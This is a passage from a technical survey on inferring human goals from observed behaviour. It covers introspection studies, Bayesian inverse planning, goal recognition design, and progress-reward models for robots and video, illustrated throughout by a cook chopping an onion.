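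An early reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that the review of earlier research was selective and that the results could reflect cues about what the experimenters expected. It also objects to the comparison with observers, because agreement between participants and observers could mean either that neither has any special insight or that both are right. Other critics reanalysed a related experiment and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They suggested that researchers study when people have such access rather than whether they have it.

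Neither side clearly won the dispute. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, an essay on introspection, contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon, who wrote in 1984 that verbal reports should again be treated as "a rich source of data" to combine with other evidence. The reliability of a report depends much on when the person gives it. When researchers checked the accounts people gave after finishing a task, they found substantial forgetting or invention in every task they tried.

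People can be mistaken about whether they intended an action. In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley found that people who were led to think about an action just before it occurred could come to believe they had caused it intentionally, when they had been forced to perform it. But it took a contrived experiment to produce this mistake, and few people doubt whether they intended an everyday action such as chopping an onion.

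Nisbett and Wilson studied the causes of people's choices, which are different from plans. The shoppers didn't know what had influenced them, but they did know that they were choosing stockings. A woman who says she is chopping an onion for soup is mostly reporting what she will do next, which we can check by waiting. Her statement that she cooks because she loves her family is much harder to check. She might cook partly from habit or to avoid an argument, and "love" is a plausible answer that an outsider would also give. People's accounts are therefore likely to be most reliable about their next few steps, which longer footage can often show anyway, and least reliable about the ends that no footage can show.

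### Where the reasons stop

A stated reason can still be strong evidence. Suppose that 90% of soup-makers would say "It's for soup" if asked about the onion, and 5% of cookery students would say the same to avoid a long explanation. The answer is then 18 times as likely from a soup-maker as from a student. A viewer at a cookery school who began at 19 to 1 against soup would now think soup about as likely as not. In the earlier example, watching the woman cook the onion left the same viewer at about 7 to 1 against soup.

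The tidy cook, who mainly enjoys the chopping, is harder to detect. She also goes on to make soup, so she might say "It's for soup" too. If she is as likely to say it as the soup-maker, the answer doesn't help tell them apart. A better question would be whether she would still chop the onion if a neighbour offered her free soup, since that offer separated the two women in the earlier example. Either woman could be wrong about what she would do, but actually offering her the soup would show whether she was. None of the datasets in the table above includes this sort of question.

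Without it, a label can't show whether the person had reached an end or had just stopped talking. More than 80% of HD-EPIC's narrations give no reason, but the participants may still have done those things for a further purpose. They were asked for a reason only when it seemed relevant, and few people would think to explain why they opened a drawer.

Some labels look like ends but may leave out a further purpose. WhyAct's reasons for playing include "relax" and "entertain yourself", and most people would accept either without asking what it was for. The remark about onion skin comes close, since not wanting to eat something unpleasant needs little further explanation. But WhyAct's workers ticked "relax" from a list after hearing a vlogger talk, and the label doesn't distinguish relaxing for enjoyment from relaxing to work better the next day.

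## Inferring goals with models of subgoals and plans

A program with a model of how people plan might work out for itself where each step fits in a plan. It would start with a list of goals a person could have, predict how someone with each goal would act, and compare the predictions with the footage. If the model included subgoals, the intermediate states a plan passes through on the way to its goal, the program could treat a chopped onion as a stage in making soup rather than as the cook's goal.

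### Working backwards from actions

Planning starts with a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning starts with the actions and looks for the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another, and expressed it with Bayes' rule:

*P*(goal | actions, environment) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, environment) × *P*(goal | environment)

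The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program scales the results so that they add up to 1. The last factor is the prior. To calculate the factor before it, the program assumes that the person is roughly rational. It plans a route to each goal, calculates how much each available action is worth to someone with that goal, and turns these values into probabilities with the softmax rule.

Suppose a program initially gives soup a probability of 50%, salad 40% and knife practice 10%. The woman chops an onion, which is equally likely under all three goals, so the probabilities don't change. Then she fetches a pot. If a soup-maker would do that next 80% of the time and the others only 4% of the time, multiplying each goal's probability by the matching rate gives 0.4, 0.016 and 0.004. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become about 95% for soup, 4% for salad and 1% for knife practice.

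Baker and colleagues give a similar example from a restaurant, where sending a cook to fetch two raw eggs helps with both a frittata and a soufflé. At that point, an observer cannot infer which dish is intended, even with more calculation. Inverse planning helps once the plans for different goals diverge, or when one goal would have made a different route more efficient.

This method compares only the goals on its list, whereas the inverse reinforcement learning discussed earlier considers every reward function that fits the behaviour. This is why it can give a definite answer where the general problem has none. However, the method can't infer that someone chopping an onion beside a simmering pot wants the onion chopped for its own sake unless a researcher has included that goal.

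### Moving figures

To find out whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed them animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them the dot was an alien heading for a goal. They compared people's judgements with three versions of inverse planning and with a rule of thumb that ignores the earlier path and picks whichever goal the dot has just moved towards. The fixed-goal model assumes that the dot has one destination throughout, so it can only treat a detour as a mistake. The changing-goal model lets the dot switch destinations on the way, and the subgoal model lets it stop somewhere else first.

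In one experiment, 16 people watched part of a path and rated how likely each of three marked destinations was. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people saw between one and four complete journeys to the same goal, then predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

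| What people judged | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the dot is heading | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Where it was heading earlier | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Which route it will take next time | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the changing-goal model at judging the current destination, because a dot usually moves towards its goal. It failed when the last move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. For example, a dot might go around a wall even though a gap in the wall was a shorter way to destination B. People then thought B unlikely, since a dot heading there would have used the gap, but the rule of thumb did not include that evidence.

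When people judged the goal at an earlier point on a path, their answers varied with the point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models had to give the same answer for every point, so both did badly. When the task was to predict a new journey, however, only the subgoal model predicted that a dot that had repeatedly stopped at one place would stop there again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, and the changing-goal model treated each stop as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes.

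A model with enough subgoals can fit any path by putting one at every turn. Bayes' rule guards against this if the prior gives complicated goals a lower probability, because an extra subgoal then becomes probable only if it explains a lot of otherwise odd movement. People were more confident of a subgoal, and the subgoal model gave it a higher probability, when the detour was longer and when the dot made it from several starting points.

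Baker and colleagues also measured how well each model explained all of an experiment's animations together. The changing-goal model did best in the two experiments on destinations, and the subgoal model did best in the experiment on routes. In each experiment, the same model also best predicted people's answers. A program could therefore use the animations to choose which of these kinds of goal to look for, but someone would still have to give it the options.

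These correlations, though impressive, show only that the models judge as people do, and people can be wrong. The stops in the mazes also differ from means. If someone goes three streets out of her way to a post office before going home, the detour is evidence that she wants something there for a reason other than getting home. A means, such as chopping ingredients for soup, usually lies on an efficient route to its end, so it produces no detour for the model to detect.

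In the earlier example, a cook ignores the ready-chopped onion in her freezer and chops a fresh one. Chopping it could be a detour of this kind or the efficient way to make a better-tasting soup. Inverse planning can distinguish these cases only if its list of possible goals includes "soup made with fresh onion" as well as "soup".

### Learning lists from repeated journeys

One journey may not be enough to show which stops a person meant to make. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, built a model that learns from several journeys. Their setting was a warehouse with nine items in three rows and three delivery points. Each job had one or more lists of items, and on each journey a worker had to collect everything on one of the lists. Workers could also pick up other items on their route if this added no steps, so passing an item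 didn't prove it was on the list.

For any proposed list, the program divides a journey into segments, each ending when the worker reaches the next item. Within each segment, it assumes that the worker takes a roughly efficient route to that item, and it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. A journey that misses an item on the list has zero probability.

The program doesn't know how many lists a job has. It uses a Dirichlet process, a way of sorting data into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. With *N* journeys, it takes each one in turn and weighs two possibilities:

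weight of an existing list = *n* / (*N* − 1 + α) × *P*(journey | that list)

weight of a new list = α / (*N* − 1 + α) × average *P*(journey | list) over all possible lists

Here *n* is the number of other journeys assigned to the existing list, and α sets how readily the program adds new lists. Nakahashi and colleagues used 8 journeys and an α of 0.015. If one list already explained the other 7, the first fractions would be about 0.998 and 0.002, so new lists would have to fit the journey about 470 times as well, on average, before the program favoured adding one. But if the journey missed an item on the existing list, the program would have to assign that journey to a different list. The program therefore adds lists as needed to fit the data, and tends to assign journeys to lists that already have many. It repeats this sorting thousands of times to estimate the probability of each list.

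In the experiment, 29 people recruited online saw 8 journeys for each of 22 jobs and worked out how many lists there were and what was on them. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.973 with their answers. A version that analysed each journey separately reached only 0.644. Much of the model's success therefore came from pooling the journeys. Predictions that assumed the worker meant to collect every item passed had a correlation of 0.495.

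Pooling several journeys can reveal a subgoal even when none of them includes a detour. In one job, every journey was an efficient route to the delivery point, but the workers kept passing through item 1 or item 3 when other routes would have been just as short. People and the model both inferred that reaching one of these items was a subgoal. If a cook could make an equally good soup with an onion or a leek and always chose the onion, her choices would suggest a preference. But if every way of making the soup requires a chopped onion, as in the earlier numerical example, seeing her chop onions repeatedly provides no further evidence.

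Nakahashi and colleagues then tested whether such a model could help an assistant. In a simulation, a Helper watched past journeys, then saw a Worker set off on a new one. The Helper had to guess which item the Worker would need from the last row and fetch it, and the Worker then planned a shorter route. A delivery added 100 points and each of the Worker's actions subtracted 2. After watching a few journeys, a Helper using the Dirichlet-process model did almost as well as one given the lists in advance. With the simpler models, the Helper's performance varied widely depending on which journeys it had seen. The task didn't require the Helper to work out why anyone wanted the items, so the test doesn't show whether it could have picked a good substitute for one that had run out.

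### Why a taxi ride need not show a liking for taxis

People often follow a familiar routine instead of planning each movement, even when a better plan exists. In computer science, an option is a multi-step routine that a planner chooses as a single unit. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city who may choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. If she takes the taxi, a program that assumes she considered every way to travel might infer that she likes sitting in taxis.

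Their model applies the softmax rule to the choice of option, with single actions included as one-step options. An observer sees only the actions, and several sequences of options could have produced the same ones. The program therefore adds up the probabilities of all of them:

*P*(actions | θ) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(actions | option sequence *i*) × Π<sub>*k*</sub> [ *e*<sup>β*Q*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>, *o*<sub>*k*</sub>)</sup> / Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *e*<sup>β*Q*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>, *o*)</sup> ]

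Here θ is a possible reward function, *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the state in which the person makes choice *k* of sequence *i*, *o*<sub>*k*</sub> is the option she picks, and *Q* is the total reward expected from picking it. Π denotes the product of the probabilities of all the choices in the sequence. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function, as in inverse planning.

Cundy and Filan first tried this on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid. The driver collects a passenger from one landmark and takes them to another. Each move normally carries a penalty of 1, but up to five squares have no penalty, perhaps because the driver enjoys those roads. The program has to work out which squares these are. The driver knows a routine for reaching a square beside one of the landmarks, such as the way to work, and often drives there first and then doubles back. A program that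 assumes step-by-step planning has to explain the extra driving by inferring that something along the way attracts the driver.

After five journeys, the program that allowed for routines gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, even though it had not been given the driver's routines. The program that ignored routines gave it less than 0.03. In a version of the test where the first program was given the routines, each extra journey lowered the probability that the second program assigned to the true reward function. Longer footage of a habit could likewise lower the probability that a system assigns to the true goal, if the system does not model habits.

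The simulated driver behaved exactly as the better program assumed, so this was a favourable test. A harder test used real people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another by clicking links. The program had to guess the target from the clicks so far, choosing between the real target and another article the same number of links away, so random guessing would be right half the time. Adding routines such as "get to the article on the United States" raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%. The best results came with about 150 routines. The four-point gain is modest, although Cundy and Filan call it a large boost, and an earlier method that used hand-picked features of the articles still did better.

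Habits matter for the onion clip too. A cook may chop by hand because she has always done it that way, although the food processor in the cupboard would be quicker. The earlier test for an interest in chopping was whether she would take an unnecessary detour to do it, and a habit can produce the same detour. A program that allows for routines is less likely to mistake one for an end, but it could also attribute a real love of chopping to habit. Which error is more likely depends on how probable the modeller makes each routine and each reward.

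Kitchen activity is far more complex than anything these methods have been tested on so far. The number of option sequences that fit a recording can grow exponentially with its length and with the number of places where a routine might end. Partly for this reason, Cundy and Filan excluded games of more than 20 clicks. They also expected their method of inferring unknown routines to fail on anything as large as Wikispeedia.

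### Dividing a task without ranking its parts

Some methods called hierarchical only divide a task into parts. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016), which learns long tasks from demonstrations, finds moments when the pattern of motion changes. If the changes occur at similar places in several demonstrations, it treats those places as subgoals. It then learns a local reward for each segment and records which subgoals the robot has reached, so that the robot can't complete them in the wrong order.

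In a simulated parking task with five demonstrations, the program found two intermediate subgoals, which corresponded to positioning the car and turning it to the right angle before reversing. After 1,250 practice attempts, a car trained with these rewards parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for inverse reinforcement learning without segments. When the car couldn't sense its own speed, it succeeded 86% of the time after 2,000 attempts, compared with under 10% without segments. But in a maze with only one route, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could already recover, adding segments made learning 60% slower.

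These are good results for teaching a robot to park, but Krishnan and colleagues assume that the real reward, success at the whole task, is already known. Their method is meant to make that reward easier to reach. Applied to a cook, it might mark the moment she puts down the knife and learn one reward for chopping and another for filling the pot. The steps would be in the right order, but the local rewards wouldn't show that chopping is a means to making the soup.

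A person can supply the ranking instead. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) ask an expert to demonstrate a whole task and name the states that a robot must pass through to complete it. The expert then gives further demonstrations only of the parts where the robot fails. In a soup recipe, a chopped onion would be such a state. The expert would know that the onion was chopped to make the soup, and the program would rely on that knowledge.

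### How long a cook can keep her goal hidden

The models so far estimate a goal from what someone has done. It's also possible to work out in advance how long actions toward different goals could look the same. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure of this called worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps a person can take before their goal becomes clear. The paper assumes that people always follow a shortest plan, that each action has one certain outcome, and that an observer sees everything.

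A sequence of actions is non-distinctive if it could begin a shortest plan for at least two goals. Worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest such sequence. In the researchers' airport example, passengers walk from an entrance to either the domestic or the international gates, and they can walk straight ahead for four steps before they have to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

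Now take a small kitchen where a cook can make soup or salad, and suppose that each dish takes six actions:

| Actions | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Take an onion, take a knife, chop | Take an onion, take a knife, chop |
| Specific to the dish | Fetch the pot, tip the onion in, light the stove | Fetch the bowl, tip the onion in, add dressing |

The cook can do all three shared actions before any of the others, so three steps can pass without revealing the dish. Her fourth action must belong to only one of the plans, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. A clip that stops after the last stroke of the knife ends at this worst point. A cook who fetches the pot first reveals her goal in one step, so other clips of chopping in the same kitchen could be unambiguous.

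For larger problems, Keren and colleagues use ordinary planning software to plan for two imaginary people at once, each with a different goal. The software counts each action they take together as slightly less than a full step. This keeps them together for as long as possible, but the reduction is too small to make either take a longer route. In the kitchen, any reduction below a sixth of a step would work. The answer is the number of actions they take before separating.

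The same researchers also try to make goals clear sooner by forbidding a few actions, without making any goal take longer to achieve. A single barrier in their airport reduces the figure from 4 to 0. In the kitchen, a household could agree that nobody takes an onion or a knife until the pot or the bowl is on the counter. Both dishes would still take six actions, but the first action would always reveal which one the cook was making. Researchers who record people cooking could ask for something similar. Even a short clip of the chopping would then show a pot or a bowl, as long as the whole counter was in view. Such an improvement isn't always possible. On the researchers' four sets of test problems, their better method found one in between 9% and 47% of cases.

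Adding the cookery student creates a harder problem. Her goal is a chopped onion, which takes three actions, and those actions also begin one of the shortest plans for soup. Keren and colleagues note that plans for two goals can overlap by at most the full length of the shorter plan, and here they do. The student therefore completes her plan without doing anything that rules out soup. Only her stopping could reveal her goal, and a clip that ends with her third action can't show that she stopped. Rearranging the kitchen wouldn't help if she used the pot to hold her chopped onion.

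Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extends the measure to people who don't follow a shortest plan. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* counts the steps a person can take before the observed actions reveal the goal, and considers where to place sensors. This version is closer to real footage. If a camera pointed only at the chopping board, the soup-maker and the salad-maker could complete all six actions and look the same in the recording.

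### Letting a language model propose the goals

All of these methods need candidate goals, and a researcher can't list everything that people might be doing in their kitchens. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to generate the candidates.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) starts with one to three demonstrations of a task. A vision-language model proposes explanations written as short computer programs, each of which turns a scene into a set of goals, ordered subgoals and constraints. For example, a program might express "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". A planner then estimates how reasonable the demonstrator's movements would have been if the explanation were true, and how specifically the explanation accounts for them. The vision-language model uses these scores to propose better explanations, and the cycle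 repeats.

The winning program can be run in a new room with different objects. On a real robot arm, this method raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 points with three, compared with planning by a vision-language model that didn't check its explanations in this way. The check matters because the same actions might serve many tasks, as Zandonati and colleagues say. A language model can propose plausible tasks, and the planner can reject those for which the demonstrator's behaviour would have been foolish.

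Other systems use the language model for more of the calculation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) generates 20 hypotheses about a character's preferences from a description of the character's workplace, along with actions the character might take, and updates the probabilities as the story continues. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model proposes a few possibilities for each belief or goal, discards unlikely ones, and estimates the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule. This avoids building a planner for every situation, but if the language model underestimates how often people chop onions for reasons other than cooking, no separate calculation will correct the error.

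A language model may also mistake the object in someone's hands for the goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes some of the explanations a model gave when choosing among supplied goals, each an arrangement of lettered blocks. In two of them, the model had seen a single move and sensibly rated every goal as equally likely, since the move could have been a step towards many arrangements. In another, it narrowed 21 goals to 8 by favouring those that involved the block that had just moved, but the real goal had little to do with that block. A person may move a block only to get at the one underneath, just as a woman may open a drawer only to get at the knife.

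### What the modeller has to supply

Even with better candidates, the program still depends on its model of how the world works. Baker and colleagues gave their programs the layout of the maze and the penalty for each movement. They also assumed that the dot knew the whole maze and always moved as it intended. Zandonati and colleagues give their planner a fixed set of operations, which in their experiments were picking up, moving and placing. A system limited to those operations could explain how a cook put an onion in a pot but not why she chopped it first.

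Gaps of this kind can make a means look like a separate goal. Suppose a woman leaves work, goes back for her keys and then walks home. Fetching the keys is part of the most efficient way to get through her locked front door. But if the model leaves out the door, her return to the office is a detour, and a subgoal model would infer that she wanted to be there. Similarly, a program that lacks the information that a soup recipe calls for softened onions might treat frying as the cook's goal.

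The list of goals causes a similar problem because the program divides all of its probability among the listed goals. In the earlier example, soup had 50%, salad 40% and knife practice 10%. If the modeller had left out knife practice, the program would give soup 56% and salad 44%, even though the student wanted neither. Some models use wider lists. When predicting new routes, the subgoal model of Baker and colleagues could place a goal or a subgoal on any square of the maze, marked or not. This covers every possible destination for the dot, but not the reasons for going there.

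In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as the final goal. The warehouse workers earned 100 points for a delivery, and the taxi driver earned 20 for dropping off a passenger. The researchers didn't ask what the customer wanted the items for, or whether the driver was saving up for something. A program that reports "soup" as the cook's final goal may likewise do so because its list of possible goals goes no further.

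A modeller can add another level of goals, such as feeding a family, selling soup at a market and testing a recipe. If the cook would make the soup the same way for each, the answer again depends entirely on the prior. A language model could improve that prior by drawing on what people generally do in home kitchens.

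## Step hierarchies in video datasets and reward models

A program doesn't have to infer every level of a plan if people have labelled the levels in the footage. *Ego4D Goal-Step* (2023), by Song, Byrne and colleagues, adds labels for goals, steps and substeps to about 48,000 segments of Ego4D recordings. For the woman with the onion, the goal might be to make soup, the step to prepare the vegetables, and the substep to chop the onion. A system trained on all three levels can learn that chopping is part of making soup, at least from recordings long enough to include both. As with Ego4D's summaries, though, the top label may name an activity without its purpose.

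### Recovering steps without step labels

In *HiERO*, Peirone, Pistilli and Averta (2025) tried to recover this kind of structure from unscripted videos and their narrations alone. They describe a cook who chops onions and carrots for a pan and, in between, fills a pot with water for pasta. The actions alternate, but they belong to two threads, preparing vegetables and cooking pasta, and both threads are part of preparing a meal.

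HiERO takes a long video, divides it into short segments of equal length, and uses an existing network, such as the one Lin and colleagues trained, to turn each segment into a list of numbers. One half of the system then combines each segment with its neighbours in time, over longer and longer stretches. The other half ignores time at first and measures how similar every pair of segments is:

*S*ᵢⱼ = exp( *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ / (κ‖*x*ᵢ‖‖*x*ⱼ‖) )

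where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the two lists of numbers and κ sets how sharply the score falls as they differ. The system treats these scores as links in a network and separates the segments where the links are weak. It then combines information only within each group, so chopping the carrot can inform the representation of chopping the onion even if the cook filled the pot in between. Training pulls each segment towards the narrations written at around the same time, and pulls segments in the same group closer together.

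HiERO outputs groups that should correspond to steps. On EgoProceL, a benchmark for finding the key steps of a procedure, it beat fully supervised methods by 12.5% on F1 without training on that task. Those methods look for only one level of step, but they also differ from HiERO in other ways, so the hierarchy may not account for the whole gain.

Peirone and colleagues call the grouping functional, but the system learns it from which actions tend to occur together. Co-occurrence is often a good clue to function, but if people usually wash up while the soup simmers, the system might wrongly group washing up with making soup. The groups also have no direction, so chopping and simmering may end up in one group with nothing to show that the cook chops in order to simmer.

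### Progress towards a named task

In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues warn that a smooth, plausible curve can still be wrong if the model ignores the task it was given. *Robometer* takes a written instruction along with the video. It samples frames up to the present and returns a progress score from 0 to 1 and a judgement of whether the task is complete.

The training scores for successful recordings use normalised time, so they still depend on where a recording ends. The Robometer team noticed that operators sometimes kept filming after they had finished, and checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended. This check helps correct recordings that run too long, but not those that stop before the purpose is visible.

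The team also paired videos with instructions for other tasks and labeled them as showing zero progress throughout, so that the model's progress estimates would depend on the instruction. This seems to have helped. Robots trained with an earlier reward model, RoboReward, often got the highest reward for picking up the wrong object. On one such task, a robot that began with a 20% success rate reached 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's.

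The zero-progress rule treats any two different instructions as different tasks. If training happened to pair a clip of chopping with "make onion soup", the model would learn that the chopping made no progress towards soup. Random pairs will rarely be related this way, so the rule probably does little harm. But the model doesn't learn from it that one task can be a step in another.

For longer tasks, a vision-language model supplies that missing structure by dividing the instruction into stages. The robot moves to the next stage when Robometer rates the current one complete. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Both reward models were used with the stages, so the comparison shows that Robometer is better at evaluating stages but doesn't measure how much the division contributed.

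### Credit for a place in a list

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, measured what the division contributes. Their model receives images from several cameras, a description of the task, and an ordered list of subtasks written by the user. It picks the subtask that is now unfinished, estimates how far that subtask has advanced, and calculates progress on the whole task as

*P* = (*k* + *p*)/*K*

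where *K* is the number of subtasks, *k* is the number that come before the chosen one, and *p* is progress on the chosen one, from 0 to 1. In a nine-part model aeroplane, someone halfway through the seventh part has a score of 6.5/9. If they drop the screw they were inserting, the score falls to 6/9, and they keep the credit for the wing they attached earlier.

Suppose a user lists five steps for soup: chop the onion, soften it, add the stock, simmer, and serve. A frame showing the chopped onion scores 1/5, or 0.2, in both a 20-second clip and a ten-minute recording. Normalised time gave the same frame 1.0 in the clip and 0.03 in the recording. A robot that has chopped the onion does not raise its score by chopping another, because the next 0.2 comes only from softening the first one.

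The 0.2 depends on how the user wrote the list, because every step counts equally, however long it takes or however much it matters. If the user divides the chopping into peeling, halving and slicing, the list has seven steps and the same chopped onion scores 3/7, or about 0.43, although nobody wants it any more than before.

To make training scores for imperfect recordings, annotators mark where each subtask ends and where the robot performs badly or loses progress. Software turns the marks into a score curve that rises more slowly during clumsy work and drops back to its value at the start of the subtask after a failure. Marking took annotators 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 when they assigned the scores themselves.

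The next table compares models that estimated progress on the whole task directly with models that used the list. The errors are in subtasks, so an error of 1 means that the estimate was typically off by a whole step:

| Model and task | Direct estimate | Using the list |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, aeroplane, 15 training recordings | 0.462 | 0.382 |
| Small model, aeroplane, 100 training recordings | 0.359 | 0.311 |
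| Small model, toy car, no training on the task | 4.541 | 3.068 |
| GPT-6, toy car, no training on the task | 1.578 | 0.524 |

The list helped most with a capable general-purpose model that had never trained on the task. The small model was slightly less accurate when trained on 15 recordings with the list than on 100 without it, so the list didn't fully replace training data.

Most of the remaining difficulty is identifying which step the robot has reached. Without training on the toy car, Grana chose the right step 69% of the time and had an error of 1.380. When it used GPT-6's choices, which were right 87% of the time, its error fell to 0.494. Grana's estimates within a step were slightly better than GPT-6's, but they were of little use when the chosen step was wrong.

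Cao and colleagues also tested whether short tasks can prepare a model for long ones. They first trained Grana on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapted it to assembling the aeroplane or the car, which takes three to five minutes. Its error was 15.8% to 28.3% lower than that of the same model without the first stage. This suggests that a short clip of chopping can teach a model what a half-chopped onion looks like, while the list shows where chopping fits into making the soup.

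The better scores also seem to help robots learn. When the researchers used Grana to give more weight to helpful movements in recorded attempts, the robot assembled each model in 58% of trials after one round, compared with 42% when every movement had equal weight. Each figure comes from 12 trials, so the difference is two successes, and in a second round it was three successes on each task.

### Steps already done and steps undone

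A list of steps implies that every step is needed. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption in a parcel-handling task with up to four stages: centring the parcel, flipping it label side up, pushing it away, and returning to the starting position. If the label already faces up, the robot skips the flip and starts with the credit for it. Similarly, a cook who started with ready-chopped onion would already have the credit for chopping. This treats chopping as a means in one important respect, because the credit is for the onion being chopped, not for the act of chopping.

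A list like Grana's also assumes that finished steps stay finished. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labels its training videos without that assumption. A successful action earns full credit, and an unfinished attempt, such as a failed grasp, provisionally earns half. If the robot later knocks over a block it had stacked, it loses the credit for stacking it.

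Their system, NimCritic, takes a video and an instruction. A vision-language model divides the video into subtasks, each built around one object, and writes down the intended goal of each. NimCritic scores the subtasks separately and combines them according to their length:

progress = (frames in earlier subtasks × their final scores + frames in this subtask × its present score) ÷ frames in the whole video

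Earlier subtasks keep their final scores, so the combined estimate doesn't deduct credit when a later subtask damages the result of an earlier one, even though the training labels do. Weighting by length also brings back the problem with normalised time, since finishing the chopping scores 1 in the 20-second clip and almost nothing in the ten-minute recording. NimCritic separately scores whether the whole task is complete, which could reveal that the clip contains no soup, but only if the instruction mentions soup.

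### Finding the steps in the reward

*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) uses its reward to identify the steps in a task. It starts with 25 demonstrations of each long task, without step labels or a record of the robot's commands. It turns each frame into a network of objects and the distances between them, leaving out the robot and giving extra weight to objects that have moved. A neural network converts this into a list of numbers. As with VIP's values, the reward is minus the distance to the goal, which is the average of these lists for the demonstrations' final frames. A second neural network adds a bonus when the arrangement of objects looks complete.

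Over a long task, this reward rises in jumps. It climbs when the drawer opens, levels off while the arm moves, and climbs again when an object goes in. The system divides the demonstrations where the slope changes sharply. It then trains a new reward and a separate routine for each part, using the last frames of that part as the goal. Each routine runs until its step is complete, much like an option, and a motion planner then moves the arm into position for the next one.

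Protopapa and colleagues compared it with rewards that people wrote by hand using exact information from the simulator:

| Reward | Division into steps | Average success on four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | None | 0% |
| Written by hand | By hand | 49.0% |
| GORDON | Automatic | 74.4% |

The first two rows give the clearest estimate of the effect of division, because people wrote the rewards for both. With the undivided reward, the robot opened the drawer every time but never put the item inside. This looks like stopping at a means, but Protopapa and colleagues attribute it to weak guidance in the later stages, not excessive reward for the first stage. The gap between the second and third rows reflects GORDON's different rewards as well as its different divisions.

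The tests were all simulated, and the simulator supplied the identity and position of every object. In a real kitchen, a robot would have to use its camera to recognise the onion before chopping, after chopping and in the soup. The goal also still comes from final frames, so a robot trained on 25 demonstrations that stopped at a chopped onion would not learn to turn on the stove.

### Which of two frames is nearer the goal

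A model that has learned from successful videos may judge progress by time alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for one version of this shortcut in *EgoTSR++*. They gave models an instruction and two frames from the same recording, asked which frame was closer to completing the task, and then asked again with the frames swapped. A model that always chose the second frame would be right every time in one order and never in the other.

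Some models came close to that. Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model, was right 91.8% of the time when the more advanced frame came second and 15.8% when it came first. From its average of 53.8% alone, a reader couldn't tell how little the model relied on what the frames showed.

EgoTSR++ describes a model trained on pairs of frames in both orders, first with written explanations of what had changed and then with answers alone. For frames far apart in a long task, the model also gets a list of subtasks. A planning model writes this list from the instruction and the first frame, so nobody has to supply it at test time. In a matched comparison, the list raised accuracy from 81.1% to 92.4% and cut the difference in accuracy between the two orders from 4.3 points to 0.1.

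This separates progress from the order in which the model receives the frames, but not entirely from the order of events, because the main training labels still count the later frame of a successful recording as the more advanced one. When Yang and colleagues tested the model on recordings with mistakes and recoveries, accuracy was 64.1%, and in 32.8% of cases where things had got worse, the model ranked the worse state higher. Adding labelled failures to the training raised accuracy to 75.9% and reduced those errors to 23.4%. Accuracy on successful recordings fell from 88.2% to 84.1%, a smaller change than the gain on recordings with mistakes.

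### Fetching and opening when they serve the goal

None of these systems has to decide which parts of an unscripted recording belong to the task. In *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) built training data for an assistant that watches someone work and gives the next instruction when it is needed. The data consists of 7,232 videos from eight first-person datasets, including Goal-Step, EPIC-KITCHENS and HD-EPIC. Each video has a goal and three levels below it: phases, steps and actions.

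A language model sorts each video's captions by whether they contribute to the goal. Its instructions are to keep preparation, such as fetching an ingredient or opening a container, "when they serve the goal", and to leave out unrelated conversations. Under this rule, the model should keep opening a drawer to get the knife in a recording of soup-making, but not opening the same drawer to put away a breakfast spoon. The model then groups the remaining actions into steps and the steps into phases. In a video about replacing a printer's toner and loading paper, "open the paper tray" is an action within the step of loading the paper.

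The finished assistant receives the goal, the last ten seconds of video and its earlier instructions. Every two seconds it either stays silent or gives guidance at one or more of the three levels. A small model trained on all three levels averaged 59.0 out of 100 on step-level guidance, compared with 49.3 when trained on steps alone. Three other models gained between 6 and 9 points.

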